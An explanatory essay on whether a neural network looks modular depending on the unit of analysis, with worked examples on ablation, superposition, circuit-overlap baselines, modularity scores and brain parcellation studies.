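# Does the Choice of Unit Decide Whether a Neural Network Looks Modular?

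## What is a module, and what units could it be made of?

Artificial neural networks compute by passing numbers through many simple operations, whose strengths are adjusted during training until the outputs are right. Researchers call such a network modular when separate parts of it do separate jobs. The idea dates back at least to the nineteenth century, when the physicians Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke described two groups of patients with damage to different parts of the brain. Broca's patients understood speech but could no longer produce it, while Wernicke's produced jumbled speech and could not understand what others said. If an artificial network is organized in the same way, an engineer could study or remove one ability without disturbing the rest.

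Whether a network looks modular can depend on the unit, meaning whatever an analysis treats as one indivisible part. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for the units in several language models that matter for tasks such as adding two numbers or answering school science questions. They first used attention heads and MLP blocks, the large building blocks of these models, as the units. Disabling the units that mattered for one task hurt performance on unrelated tasks about as much as on that task, so the models looked unspecialized. Then they used single neurons as the units, with the same models and tasks, and performance on most tasks fell far more when the task's own neurons were disabled than when another task's were.

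### Three meanings of "modular"

Some of the confusion comes from the word "module," which has at least three meanings. A network can be modular in one sense and not in another.

Structural modularity is about wiring. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) treats neurons as the nodes of a graph, and a module as a group with dense connections among its own members and sparse connections to other groups. A common score for this is Q, which Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, write as

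Q = (1/M) Σ (A_ij − P_ij) δ(g_i, g_j)

Here M is the number of connections, and A_ij is 1 if neuron i connects to neuron j. P_ij is the chance of that connection if we shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections the same. The last factor is 1 when both neurons belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. So Q measures how much more of the wiring lies inside the groups than we would expect by chance. With two equal groups, Q can't exceed 0.5.

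Béna and Goodman tested whether groups of neurons that are wired as separate clusters also do separate jobs. They built about the simplest network that could be modular, with two groups of 100 neurons, dense connections inside each group and an adjustable number between them. Each group received its own handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether the digits had the same parity (both odd or both even). The groups therefore needed to exchange only a single bit, and each was free to specialize in its own digit. They measured specialization in three ways, including how well a small readout from one group could identify each digit. At a Q of 0.35, which in this network means that about 18% of the possible cross-connections exist, they found little or no specialization. On two of the three measures, specialization began to rise only when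 Q was above 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections left.

These are toy networks, and the thresholds surely won't carry over to larger ones. But Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found qualitatively similar behavior across several variants of the architecture, with specialization appearing mainly when the network was short of resources. Even a single counterexample is enough to show that clustered wiring doesn't imply that the clusters do separate jobs.

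Under selectivity, a part counts as specialized if it responds to one kind of input and not to others, like a neuron in a vision network that fires for curves. Selectivity is easy to measure because the researcher only has to observe the network's activity, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A neuron might respond to French text because of some other property that French text tends to have, or it might respond to French itself while nothing later in the network uses its output. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the units that interpretability researchers work with, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) warn that units often correlate with a concept without carrying its effect on the output.

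The remaining meaning is about damage. A network is modular in this sense if harming one part takes away one ability and spares another. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* gives the general reason for preferring this kind of evidence: a manipulation can separate the causes of a behavior from things that merely vary along with it. In artificial networks the damage goes by the name of ablation. The researcher runs the network, replaces a unit's activity with something else, and sees what breaks. The replacement can be zero, the unit's average over many inputs, or its value on some different input (resample ablation). Zero is the simplest choice and a slightly odd one, since nothing guarantees that zero is a neutral value for that unit. Mueller and colleagues write the effect of such a replacement as

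effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where m is some measure of the output on input x, z₁ is the unit's natural value and z₂ is the value that the researcher forces on it.

One such result is weak evidence by itself. If damage to part A harms task 1 and spares task 2, task 1 may just be harder, so that any damage would affect it first. But if damage to part B harms task 2 and spares task 1, a difference in difficulty can't explain both results. Such a pair of results is called a double dissociation, and *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* uses Broca's and Wernicke's areas as the standard example. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call double dissociation the gold standard for modularity and describe selectivity as a proxy that researchers use in its place. That seems right, because a claim of modularity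 implies that one ability could be removed and another kept, and only damage tests this directly.

A double dissociation still doesn't prove that a system is modular. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites work in which distributed networks produced double dissociations without having separable components in any strong sense. The philosopher Jerry Fodor also required much more of a module, including that it run without drawing on the rest of the system's information. Failed dissociations are hard to interpret too. Mueller and colleagues note that when a researcher ablates one attention head, other heads sometimes compensate, so removing a head can have little visible effect even if that head matters.

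It also helps to think of modularity as a matter of degree. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses "functional specialization" for cases where a function consistently recruits only one part of a system, and "modularity" for cases where that specialization is very pronounced. No one has set a threshold between the two.

### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers, and a transformer offers plenty of candidates for the unit. Take Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of 2,304 numbers, a vector. That vector then passes through 26 layers, and each layer adds something to it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the step as

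h_new = h_old + a + f

where a comes from the layer's attention block and f from its MLP block. The running total h is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, but every block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so an early block can affect a much later one directly.

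The attention block moves information between tokens. It consists of several attention heads, eight per layer in Gemma-2-2B, and each head selects some earlier tokens and copies information from them to the current one. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads in a layer work in parallel and that their outputs add up, so one head can be removed without changing the outputs of the others in that layer.

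The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each token separately. In this model, it multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of 9,216 numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to get back to 2,304 numbers. Each number in the longer list is an MLP neuron. Heads and whole MLP blocks are both called components.

Other units don't appear in the model's parts list. A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's activations, such as 0.8 times one neuron's activation plus 0.6 times another's. Several directions span a subspace. A dictionary feature is a direction from a list learned by a method, such as a sparse autoencoder, that approximates each activation using only a few entries from the list. The table's counts for Gemma-2-2B follow Li and Subramani.

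| Unit | What it is | Number in Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | one attention block and one MLP block | 26 |
| Component | an attention head or an MLP block | 234 (208 heads, 26 blocks) |
| MLP neuron | one hidden number inside an MLP block | 239,616 |
| Dictionary feature | one entry in a learned list of directions | 425,984 in one published set |
| Direction or subspace | any weighted combination of activations, or several | no limit |

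Li and Subramani compared five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The number of components ranges from 234 in Gemma-2-2B, which has unusually few heads, to 1,188, and the number of MLP neurons ranges from 229,376 to 350,208. Each model has roughly 300 to 1,000 times as many MLP neurons as components.

Each unit has a drawback. Layers are so few that even a slow method can test them all, but as Mueller and colleagues put it, a full layer encodes many features and has many causal roles, so learning that a layer matters explains little. Heads are still few enough to list, but almost every one has several functions. Neurons can be tested one by one, but testing every set of them soon becomes infeasible, since n neurons form 2ⁿ sets. Directions are the most flexible unit, but there are infinitely many of them, so researchers need an additional tool to find the interesting ones, and that tool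 introduces its own errors.

The word "feature" also has several meanings in this literature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers use it for neurons, directions, dictionary entries and circuit nodes, and attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

### Size is one choice and basis is another

Choosing a unit involves choosing its size and a basis. These choices are better kept apart, though people tend to discuss both as a question of granularity. Size ranges from a whole layer down to a single neuron. The basis is the set of directions used to describe a layer's activity. Changing the basis gives a different description of the same activity without changing the size of the units.

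A layer with two neurons is enough to see the difference. Suppose job A depends on the sum of the two activations and job B on the first minus the second. If the activations are 3 and 1, A receives 4 and B receives 2. Ablating the first neuron by setting it to zero changes these to 1 and −1, which ruins both jobs. Ablating the second neuron instead also ruins both, so by this test the layer has no modules.

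But one can also describe the activity along the diagonals, where (3, 1) is 2 × (1, 1) plus 1 × (1, −1). Removing the first piece leaves (1, −1), so A receives 0 and B still receives 2. Removing the second leaves (2, 2), so A still receives 4 and B receives 0. This is a perfect double dissociation in the same layer, and each unit is one dimension wide, just as the neurons were.

Saha and colleagues argue that a network can be modular even if none of its neurons is specialized, contrary to a common inference. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that studying single neurons won't help us understand a network that keeps its information in subspaces that span many neurons.

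In practice, comparisons often change more than one thing. Going from neurons to dictionary features changes both the basis and the number of units. Li and Subramani went from components to neurons, which made the units smaller but also excluded attention heads from the analysis, because MLP neurons subdivide only the MLP blocks.

### When are the neuron axes special?

Even if any basis is allowed, neurons are a reasonable place to start because some of the network's arithmetic depends on the neuron basis in particular.

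Inside an MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on each number separately. The ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone, so it turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Along the diagonals, the same pair has the coordinates 0 and √2. Neither is negative, so a ReLU acting along the diagonals would change nothing. Because the function gives different results in different bases, rotating the axes it acts along would change the network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis singled out in this way a privileged basis. It encourages features to line up with neurons during training but doesn't guarantee that they will.

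By contrast, everything that enters or leaves the residual stream passes through a matrix. If someone rotated the whole stream and built the opposite rotation into every matrix that takes input from it, the model would compute exactly the same function in different coordinates. The 1,000th number in the stream is therefore no more natural a unit than any other direction in the same space.

Trained models don't quite fit this theory. In large transformers, a few coordinates of the stream take on values far larger than the rest. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found 20 to 60 such outliers among the 1,280 coordinates of a typical layer in a 200-million-parameter model. Randomly rotating the finished model hardly changed its performance, and new models trained with random rotations built in learned just as well, so the computation doesn't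 depend on the special coordinates. The researchers provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately and so favors the axes along which the parameters are defined. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the outliers in a 12-million-parameter model and reported that models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent don't have them. The special axes look like a side effect of training, so they are a poor reason to treat the stream's coordinates as parts.

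### Superposition

Even where the neuron axes are special, many neurons respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents.

A layer with n dimensions can represent more than n features. Only n directions can be at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. If each feature has one of these directions, an active feature looks like a faint activation of many others. The network can tolerate this interference as long as few features are active at once. Formally, if W is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, the layer is in superposition when WᵀW has no inverse, which is always the case when there are more columns than dimensions.

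Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training toy models to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were always active, the model kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the model kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbors in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also appears at about 31% strength along each neighboring direction. The interference along the other two directions is negative, so a ReLU can set it to zero.

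The paper says it was very unclear what would generalize from these small networks to real ones. But if several features share a neuron, ablating the neuron damages all of them, and jobs that use different features will seem to use the same parts. A rotation fixed this in the two-neuron layer, but it can't fully do so here because there are more features than axes. This is why researchers use dictionaries with more entries than the layer has dimensions, although *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that such a decomposition is not unique.

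Superposition doesn't rule out modules, either. The features used for job A could lie in one subspace and those for job B in another, so that ablating one subspace would leave the other job intact. Saha and colleagues stress that superposition describes how features share space, while only an ablation can show whether two jobs depend on each other.

### Circuits and overlap

To compare tasks, researchers usually extract a circuit for each. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are the chosen units and whose edges are the routes by which one unit's output reaches another. A circuit is a small subgraph that accounts for the network's behavior on one task. Rai and colleagues note that the term originally meant connections between features and later work extended it to components.

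A well-known circuit needs just two attention heads. The first marks each token with the token that came before it. When a text begins to repeat an unusual surname, the second head uses those marks to find what followed last time and raises the probability of the same continuation. Most circuits are much bigger and come from an automated search, which scores every unit by its estimated effect on the answer and keeps those with the highest scores.

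A circuit isn't necessarily a module, because it only has to account for one task, and the same units could be essential to every other task as well. One quick check is the overlap between two circuits, which is the number of units they share divided by the number that appear in either (the Jaccard index). Two circuits of 20 units each, with 10 in common, have an overlap of 10/30, or one third. For comparison, two circuits that each contain a random tenth of a large network's units would have an overlap of about 0.05.

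Overlap doesn't measure how tasks use a shared unit. For example, two tasks might rely on entirely different neurons inside the same MLP block. Their overlap there is 1 if the unit is the block, but 0 if the unit is the neuron.

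## Why can changing the unit change the answer?

The jump from 0 to 1 in the last example follows from simple arithmetic, not from anything unusual about the tasks or the network. The same is true of several other ways that changing the unit can reverse the conclusion about modularity. Toy examples are enough to show this, and they also show what an experimenter has to check before trusting a difference between the results from two units.

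### Merging small units into large ones

In a hypothetical network of 100 blocks with 1,000 neurons each, two tasks each depend on a random 1% of the neurons and share none. Their overlap is 0 when the units are neurons.

If the units are blocks instead, a task uses a block when it depends on at least one neuron inside it. The chance that a given block contains none of a task's neurons is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Both tasks therefore almost certainly use all 100 blocks, and their overlap is 1. Damage tests change in the same way. Ablating the first task's neurons leaves all of the second task's neurons working, but ablating the first task's blocks ablates the whole network.

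To interpret these overlaps, we need to know what chance alone would produce. Suppose two tasks each pick a fraction p of the units at random. They will share about p² of the units and cover 2p − p² between them, so the expected overlap is about

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

which gives the earlier figure of about 0.05 when p is 10%. The table applies this formula to the imaginary network, including two intermediate sizes of unit.

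| Neurons per unit | Share of units each task uses | Overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The raw overlap rises from 0 to 1 but stays close to the level expected by chance. The apparent contradiction between neurons and blocks mostly disappears when each overlap is compared with its own chance baseline. The bottom row is useless as evidence because its overlap would be 1 whether the tasks shared all of their neurons or none.

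If the first task's 1,000 neurons all sat in one block and the second task's all sat in another, the block overlap would also be 0. Merging neurons into larger units hides a separation only when the boundaries of those units cut across it. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they divide a brain into regions.

Baselines in real studies can differ as much as those in the table. When Li and Subramani kept the top tenth of Gemma-2-2B's components for each example, they typically kept about 22 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and 2 of its 208 attention heads. Two random sets with that composition would share about 22 × 22/26 = 18.6 MLP blocks, for an overlap of about 0.63. The neuron circuits for the same model averaged 2,242 of 239,616 neurons, which gives a chance overlap of about 0.005. An overlap of 0.6 would therefore be close to chance for the components but more than 100 times chance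 for the neurons.

One could also ignore the types and draw 24 of the 234 components at random, which gives a baseline of only 0.05. I'd want to see both baselines, because exceeding 0.05 could just mean that MLP blocks rank highly for every task, while exceeding 0.63 would mean that the tasks rely on the same *particular* MLP blocks.

The opposite mistake is to treat a small overlap as no overlap. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) looked in BERT, an older language model, for neurons that help detect text written by particular AI models. The sets for different AI models overlapped by 0.073 on average. But two random sets of those sizes, drawn from 9,216 neurons, would overlap by about 0.003, so the observed overlap was about 24 times what would be expected by chance.

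A baseline also needs a measure of spread. If both sets have a fixed size, the number of units they share by chance follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) uses this distribution to calculate how often chance alone would produce a given overlap between two sets of ten attention heads. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods* (2019) gives a simulation method that repeatedly resamples each set separately, which breaks any relationship between them, and recomputes the overlap each time.

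Even a good baseline can fail to reveal a problem in how researchers selected the units. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, then compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of a model that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. The circuits overlapped a lot when compared by their ten top-scoring attention heads, but little when compared by groups of connections, sometimes about as little as random circuits. Some heads had equal scores, however, and the overlap in heads fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke these ties at random instead of by a fixed rule. A fixed rule such as "lowest number first" will pick the same heads in both models regardless of how the models work.

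### Finding clusters in the wiring

Structural modularity depends on scale too. The score Q from the previous section comes from the physicists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan, who defined it in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. It is easier to work with as a sum over modules:

Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

Here L is the number of links in the whole network, l is the number inside a module, and d is the number of link ends attached to that module's nodes. The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the module, and the second is the share we would expect by chance.

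Researchers usually search for the division with the highest Q and treat its groups as the modules. Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, showed that this can fail even when the modules are obvious. In their example, 30 cliques form a ring. Each clique has five nodes, all linked to one another, and a single link runs from each clique to the next. That makes 10 links and 22 link ends per clique, and 330 links in total. Treating each clique as a module gives

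Q = 30 × [10/330 − (22/660)²] = 0.876

while merging neighboring cliques in pairs gives

Q = 15 × [21/330 − (44/660)²] = 0.888

so the search returns 15 modules instead of 30.

Random rewiring would put an average of 22 × 22/660 = 0.73 links between any two cliques. Neighboring cliques have one link, which is more than 0.73, so merging them raises Q. In a ring of only 20 such cliques, the expected number would be 1.1, and the cliques would stay separate. The cliques and their neighbors are the same in both rings, so whether merging two of them raises Q depends on the size of the rest of the network.

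Fortunato and Barthélemy call this the resolution limit. In the most favorable case, where each module has one link to its neighbor and one to the rest of the network, two equal modules can merge if each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal links. For the ring of 30 cliques, that threshold is 12.8 links, and each clique has only 10. Finer units usually mean more nodes and more links, so changing the unit also changes which modules this method can find.

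A common remedy is to multiply the second term by a number λ, the resolution parameter:

Q_λ = Σ [ l/L − λ(d/2L)² ]

This version comes from Reichardt and Bornholdt's *Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection*, and λ = 1 gives the ordinary Q. Raising λ penalizes large modules more, so the search returns smaller ones. *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework* (2021) likens changing λ to zooming in and out, and describes sweeps that repeat the search at many values. For the ring, a formula in Lancichinetti and Fortunato's *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) shows that the cliques separate once λ exceeds 660/484, or about 1.36. They don't start to break up until λ is around 30, so a wide range of values works.

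The ring is an easy case because all of its modules have the same size. Lancichinetti and Fortunato also considered a network with two cliques of 13 nodes each and one large, randomly wired cluster with about 100 links per node. A single link connects each pair of clusters. A low λ merges the cliques, and a high λ splits the large cluster. Once the large cluster has more than about 230 nodes, no value of λ avoids both errors. Sweeping λ is still worth doing, but the right division may not appear anywhere in the sweep.

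Comparing Q between units is also risky. For m identical groups with no links between them, Q is 1 − 1/m, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.97 for 30. The groups are completely separate in both cases, and the network with 30 scores higher only because it has more of them.

Collapsing the ring's cliques into single nodes shows how much depends on the details of a merger. *Size reduction of complex networks preserving modularity* proves that merging nodes of the same module leaves Q unchanged, provided that the new node keeps their mutual links as a link to itself. But suppose an analyst drops these self-links. What remains is a plain ring of 30 nodes and 30 links, with no clusters at all. Cutting it into six stretches of five nodes still gives

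Q = 6 × [4/30 − (10/60)²] = 0.63

Fortunato and Barthélemy note that researchers usually take values of Q above 0.3 or 0.4 as a clear sign of modules, and the plain ring easily exceeds that. They also warn that a value of Q is meaningful only when compared with the value for a similar random network. The comparison is needed because random networks contain chance clusters that a search for the best division will find, as Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*. It would show that the plain ring's high score is not a sign of modules, since rewiring the ring so that every node keeps two links can only produce other loops, which score about as high or higher.

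### Rotating the axes

The two-neuron layer in the previous section showed that a change of basis alone can reverse the verdict. To measure the damage in such a layer, suppose that it stores two independent signals, a and b, as

n₁ = (a + b)/√2 and n₂ = (a − b)/√2

If we delete the second neuron, the next layer gets (a + b)/2 in place of both signals. If a and b vary equally around zero, each signal loses exactly half of its variance, whichever neuron we delete. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees still separates the signals completely.

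Less extreme angles give intermediate results. If the signals lie at an angle θ to the neuron axes, deleting the neuron closest to a removes a fraction cos²θ of a's variance and sin²θ of b's. At 0 degrees the losses are 100% and 0%, at 20 degrees they are 88% and 12%, and at 45 degrees they are both 50%. An experimenter who tested only neurons would report strong, moderate and no specialization in these three layers, even though the two signals are perfectly separable in all of them.

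Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) give a similar example in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, using a network that computes whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a 20-degree rotation, and it answers "true" if the sum of the neurons' values exceeds 1.8. It gets all four cases right.

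To test whether the first neuron represents the first input, one can run the network on the inputs (0, 1) and replace that neuron's value with its value from a run on (1, 1). If the neuron carried only the first input, the network should now behave as if both inputs were 1. But the transplanted value of 0.60 and the second neuron's value of 0.94 add up to only 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". Once the hidden values are rotated back by 20 degrees, every such transplant has the predicted effect. Geiger and colleagues point out that the first, negative result was spurious because the choice of basis was arbitrary. Their method uses gradient descent to find suitable rotations in trained networks, where nobody knows the angle in advance.

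Rotation alone can give each signal its own coordinate only if the two signals lie at right angles, because rotations preserve angles. If a and b lie along directions 45 degrees apart, separating them takes a linear map that also stretches the space. A map's condition number is its largest stretch divided by its smallest, and in two dimensions separating directions at an angle φ requires a condition number of cot(φ/2). That is 1 at 90 degrees, 2.4 at 45 degrees, and about 115 at 1 degree. Separating two nearly identical directions is possible in principle, but only with a map that greatly magnifies small differences, including noise.

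### Too much freedom

Smaller units and more flexible maps both make it easier to find a separation. Small enough units or a flexible enough map can make any two tasks look separate, and the finding is then trivial.

When units are small, noise alone can make a network look modular. Two random selections of 1% of a network's neurons overlap by only 0.005, so a method that picked neurons at random would make each task appear to have its own. One check is to split one task's examples in half and select neurons for each half separately. If these two selections overlap as little as those for two different tasks, the low overlap between tasks isn't evidence of specialization. Li and Subramani's consistency measure, which tracks how often the same units recur across examples of one task, serves the same purpose.

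Flexible maps can overfit. Suppose a researcher flips a coin for each of 2,000 examples and looks for a direction in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream along which the activations match the coin flips. Finding it means solving 2,000 linear equations with 2,304 unknowns, which has an exact solution if the activations are linearly independent. A second set of coin flips will have its own direction. On these examples, the layer seems to contain two separate, perfectly readable signals, even though neither exists. Both directions would do no better than chance on new examples, so researchers need to test a proposed separation on data they didn't use to find it.

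Testing on new data is no longer a reliable safeguard if the map can be nonlinear and arbitrarily complicated. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves under fairly weak assumptions that such maps can match any network to any algorithm, including one with two separate parts. Researchers therefore have to limit the map, for example to rotations or to linear maps with a bounded condition number. A separation that needs only a reordering of the neurons is a stronger finding than one that needs a rotation, which in turn is stronger than one that needs a map that stretches the space.

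Random controls help show how much of a result comes from the method. When Li and Subramani ablated a circuit, they compared the damage with that from ablating a random set of components outside the circuit, with the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. They found the circuits on 1,000 examples per task and measured the damage on 200 others. This design is sensible, but large circuits can leave too few components outside for a matching set. If a circuit contains 22 of 26 MLP blocks, only four remain to draw from.

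A learned map needs a control that is equally flexible. Saha and colleagues tested such controls on ten small recurrent networks that had to report either the motion or the color of a stimulus. Their score is the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two side effects, with a minimum of zero. The learned linear maps scored 0.261 on average, while random maps with the same amounts of stretching scored 0.0009 and maps trained on shuffled targets scored 0.010. The shuffled targets are the more demanding control because the training procedure searches just as hard for a separation, even though none exists.

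They also tried the method on a pair of properties that can't be separated. In images of handwritten digits, the exact content of an image determines which digit it shows, so no subspace can hold all of the content and exclude the digit. The method failed to separate the two, as it should have, but it did separate content from artistic style. These results still call for some caution because some of the maps for image models had condition numbers of around 10,000. In a two-dimensional layer, that much stretching could separate directions about a hundredth of a degree apart. Saha and colleagues report that the separation also appeared at much lower condition numbers, which makes extreme stretching a less likely explanation.

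## What happened when neuroscientists changed the unit?

Neuroscientists had to choose a unit long before AI researchers did, and their choice is harder because nobody has a complete list of the brain's parts. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but a human brain has tens of billions of them and no method can record them all. Functional MRI (fMRI), the usual way to observe a living human brain at work, tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It gives one signal per voxel, a cube of tissue a few millimeters across that contains hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Most researchers who study the brain as a network then merge voxels into larger regions, using a division called a parcellation, or atlas.

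*Defining nodes in complex brain networks* (Stanley, Moussa and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 155 fMRI studies of this kind and found networks with 70 to 140,000 nodes. Of these studies, 86 defined their nodes with anatomical atlases and 32 used single voxels.

Stanley and colleagues also measured what merging voxels into regions does to the signal. In scans of ten people at rest, the positive correlations between nodes averaged 0.221 for atlas regions and 0.159 for voxels, as one would expect if averaging removes noise. But among the strongest connections, which researchers usually keep, the regions averaged 0.421 and the voxels 0.55. They concluded that merging also destroys real signal by averaging voxels with different activity, which was one reason they favored voxels. Part of the 0.55 could be an artifact, though, since neighboring voxels share blood flow and the scanner blurs them together.

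### From 100 nodes to 4,000

In 2010, Andrew Zalesky and colleagues tested how much the number of nodes matters for the brain's wiring. They used diffusion MRI, which infers the routes of nerve fibers from the movement of water, and built networks with about 100 to 4,000 nodes. One of their questions was whether these networks are small-world, meaning that a node's neighbors tend to have links to each other and yet only a few steps separate any two nodes. The usual score is

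σ = (C / C_random) / (L / L_random)

Here C is the clustering coefficient, the share of a node's pairs of neighbors that are linked, averaged over nodes. L is the average number of steps between two nodes, and the "random" values come from a comparable network with shuffled links. *Age Related Changes in Topological Properties of Brain Functional Network* gives the standard cutoff for calling a network small-world, a σ above 1.

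The brain passed this test at every scale, but its score rose from 1.9 with a standard atlas of about 100 regions to 53.6 with 4,000 randomly drawn regions.

Much of that increase could come from the baseline. In a random network of N nodes with k links each, C_random is about k/N. With 10 links per node, that is 0.1 for 100 nodes and 0.0025 for 4,000, so σ would rise 40-fold if C and the ratio of path lengths stayed the same. The measured rise was 28-fold. The comparison is rough because real parcellations don't hold the number of links per node constant, but it shows why nobody should compare σ between studies that used different numbers of nodes. Zalesky and colleagues gave the same warning, and also found that different parcellations with the same number of nodes gave consistent values.

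*A review of structural and functional brain networks* calls small-world properties "atlas independent." That is fair if the question is only whether the brain is small-world, because the brain is so far above the cutoff that no reasonable choice of nodes changes the answer.

The choice of unit seems to matter more for locating particular regions than for describing the whole network. In *The human brain connectome weighted by the myelin content* (2023), Nelson, Royer and colleagues looked for hubs, the regions with an outsized role in connecting the others. The network was small-world and had a tightly connected core of hubs at every size from 100 to 900 nodes, but the location of the hubs appeared to depend on the number of nodes. The core disappeared when they weighted each connection by its myelin, the insulation around nerve fibers, so the definition of a connection can matter as much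 as the definition of a node.

### Modularity can rise while clustering falls

In *Parcellation-induced variation of empirical and simulated brain connectomes*, Domhof, Jung and colleagues (2021) applied 19 parcellations, with 31 to 210 regions, to scans of the same 200 healthy adults. As the number of regions grew, the modularity score rose and the clustering coefficient fell, both in the brain's wiring and in networks built from correlated activity. *Multi-Granularity Whole-Brain Segmentation Based Functional Network Analysis Using Resting-State fMRI* likewise reports higher clustering for coarser divisions.

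Neuroscientists use both modularity and the clustering coefficient to measure segregation, the degree to which a network splits into separate groups. Domhof and colleagues point out that modularity is calculated across the entire network, while the clustering coefficient is calculated one node at a time. Finer parcellations can therefore have more pronounced subnetworks even though they have fewer tightly linked triplets.

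A small made-up network shows how splitting regions can do this. Suppose a brain has four regions, A1, A2, B1 and B2, each connected to the other three. Every region's neighbors are connected to each other, so the clustering coefficient is 1. No division of the four regions gives a Q above 0.

Now split each region into halves. Suppose that the four halves of A1 and A2 form a square, in which each has links to two others, that the B halves do the same, and that each A half also has one link to a B half. No three halves form a triangle, so the clustering coefficient is 0. But the A group and the B group each contain 4 of the 12 links, which gives

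Q = 2 × [4/12 − (12/24)²] = 0.17

The wiring is the same in both descriptions, but 4 of the 12 links run between two halves of one region. The coarse description drops these self-links, which changes Q just as it did for the ring of cliques. Domhof and colleagues set self-connections to zero before computing anything, so this effect probably contributes to their result. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because their measures also use connection strengths.

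The number of regions, N, accounted for much of the variation in both scores. When Domhof and colleagues removed its effect by fitting the curve a/N + b, the differences between atlases shrank but didn't vanish. People's rankings also varied more between atlases for the modularity of their wiring than for the modularity of their activity. A researcher who wants to link modular wiring to a disease therefore can't assume that patients would rank in the same order with a different atlas.

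The same atlas can raise measured modularity for one kind of connection and lower it for another. *Impact of brain parcellation on prediction performance in models of cognition* (Litwińczuk, Muhlert and colleagues, 2024) compared five atlases, with 93 to 278 regions, on 249 people. An anatomical atlas with 166 regions produced high modularity for structural connections (nerve fibers) but low modularity for functional ones (correlated activity). The number of regions can't explain this difference, because it was the same in both cases. The reason may be that anatomical borders fit fiber bundles better than they fit patterns of activity.

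Litwińczuk and colleagues compared how well different parcellations predicted age, sex, education and five kinds of cognitive ability, and no parcellation was best for all of them. Global measures of the network, including modularity, predicted none of these better than chance.

### Regions or patterns?

These measurements follow a much older dispute about whether abilities have specific locations in the brain. In the 1920s, the psychologist Karl Lashley removed pieces of cortex from rats and tested the animals in mazes. His *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929) reported that the rats' errors depended on how much cortex was missing and hardly at all on which part. He called this mass action, and it seemed to contradict the evidence from Broca's and Wernicke's patients.

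But a rat can learn a maze using sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own movements, and a bigger lesion is likely to remove more of these. A brain with a separate part for each sense could produce the same results, so the choice of task can hide separate parts just as the choice of unit can. Lashley accepted that recognizing visual patterns depended on the visual cortex, so the disagreement was mostly about complex tasks.

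Brain imaging revived the dispute in the 1990s. Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun (1997) found a patch on the underside of the brain that responded more to faces than to common objects in 12 of the 15 people they scanned. In further tests, it also responded more to faces than to scrambled faces, houses or hands. They named it the fusiform face area, and the title of their paper called it "a module."

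James Haxby and colleagues (2001) used similar scans but looked at the pattern of responses across many voxels. Six people viewed faces, cats, houses, chairs, shoes and other objects. The researchers split each person's data in half and found that, in 96% of comparisons, the pattern for a category such as shoes in one half was more similar to the pattern for the same category in the other half than to the pattern for a different one. The method still worked when they left out the voxels that responded most strongly to that category. They concluded that the brain represents faces and objects with distributed, overlapping patterns.

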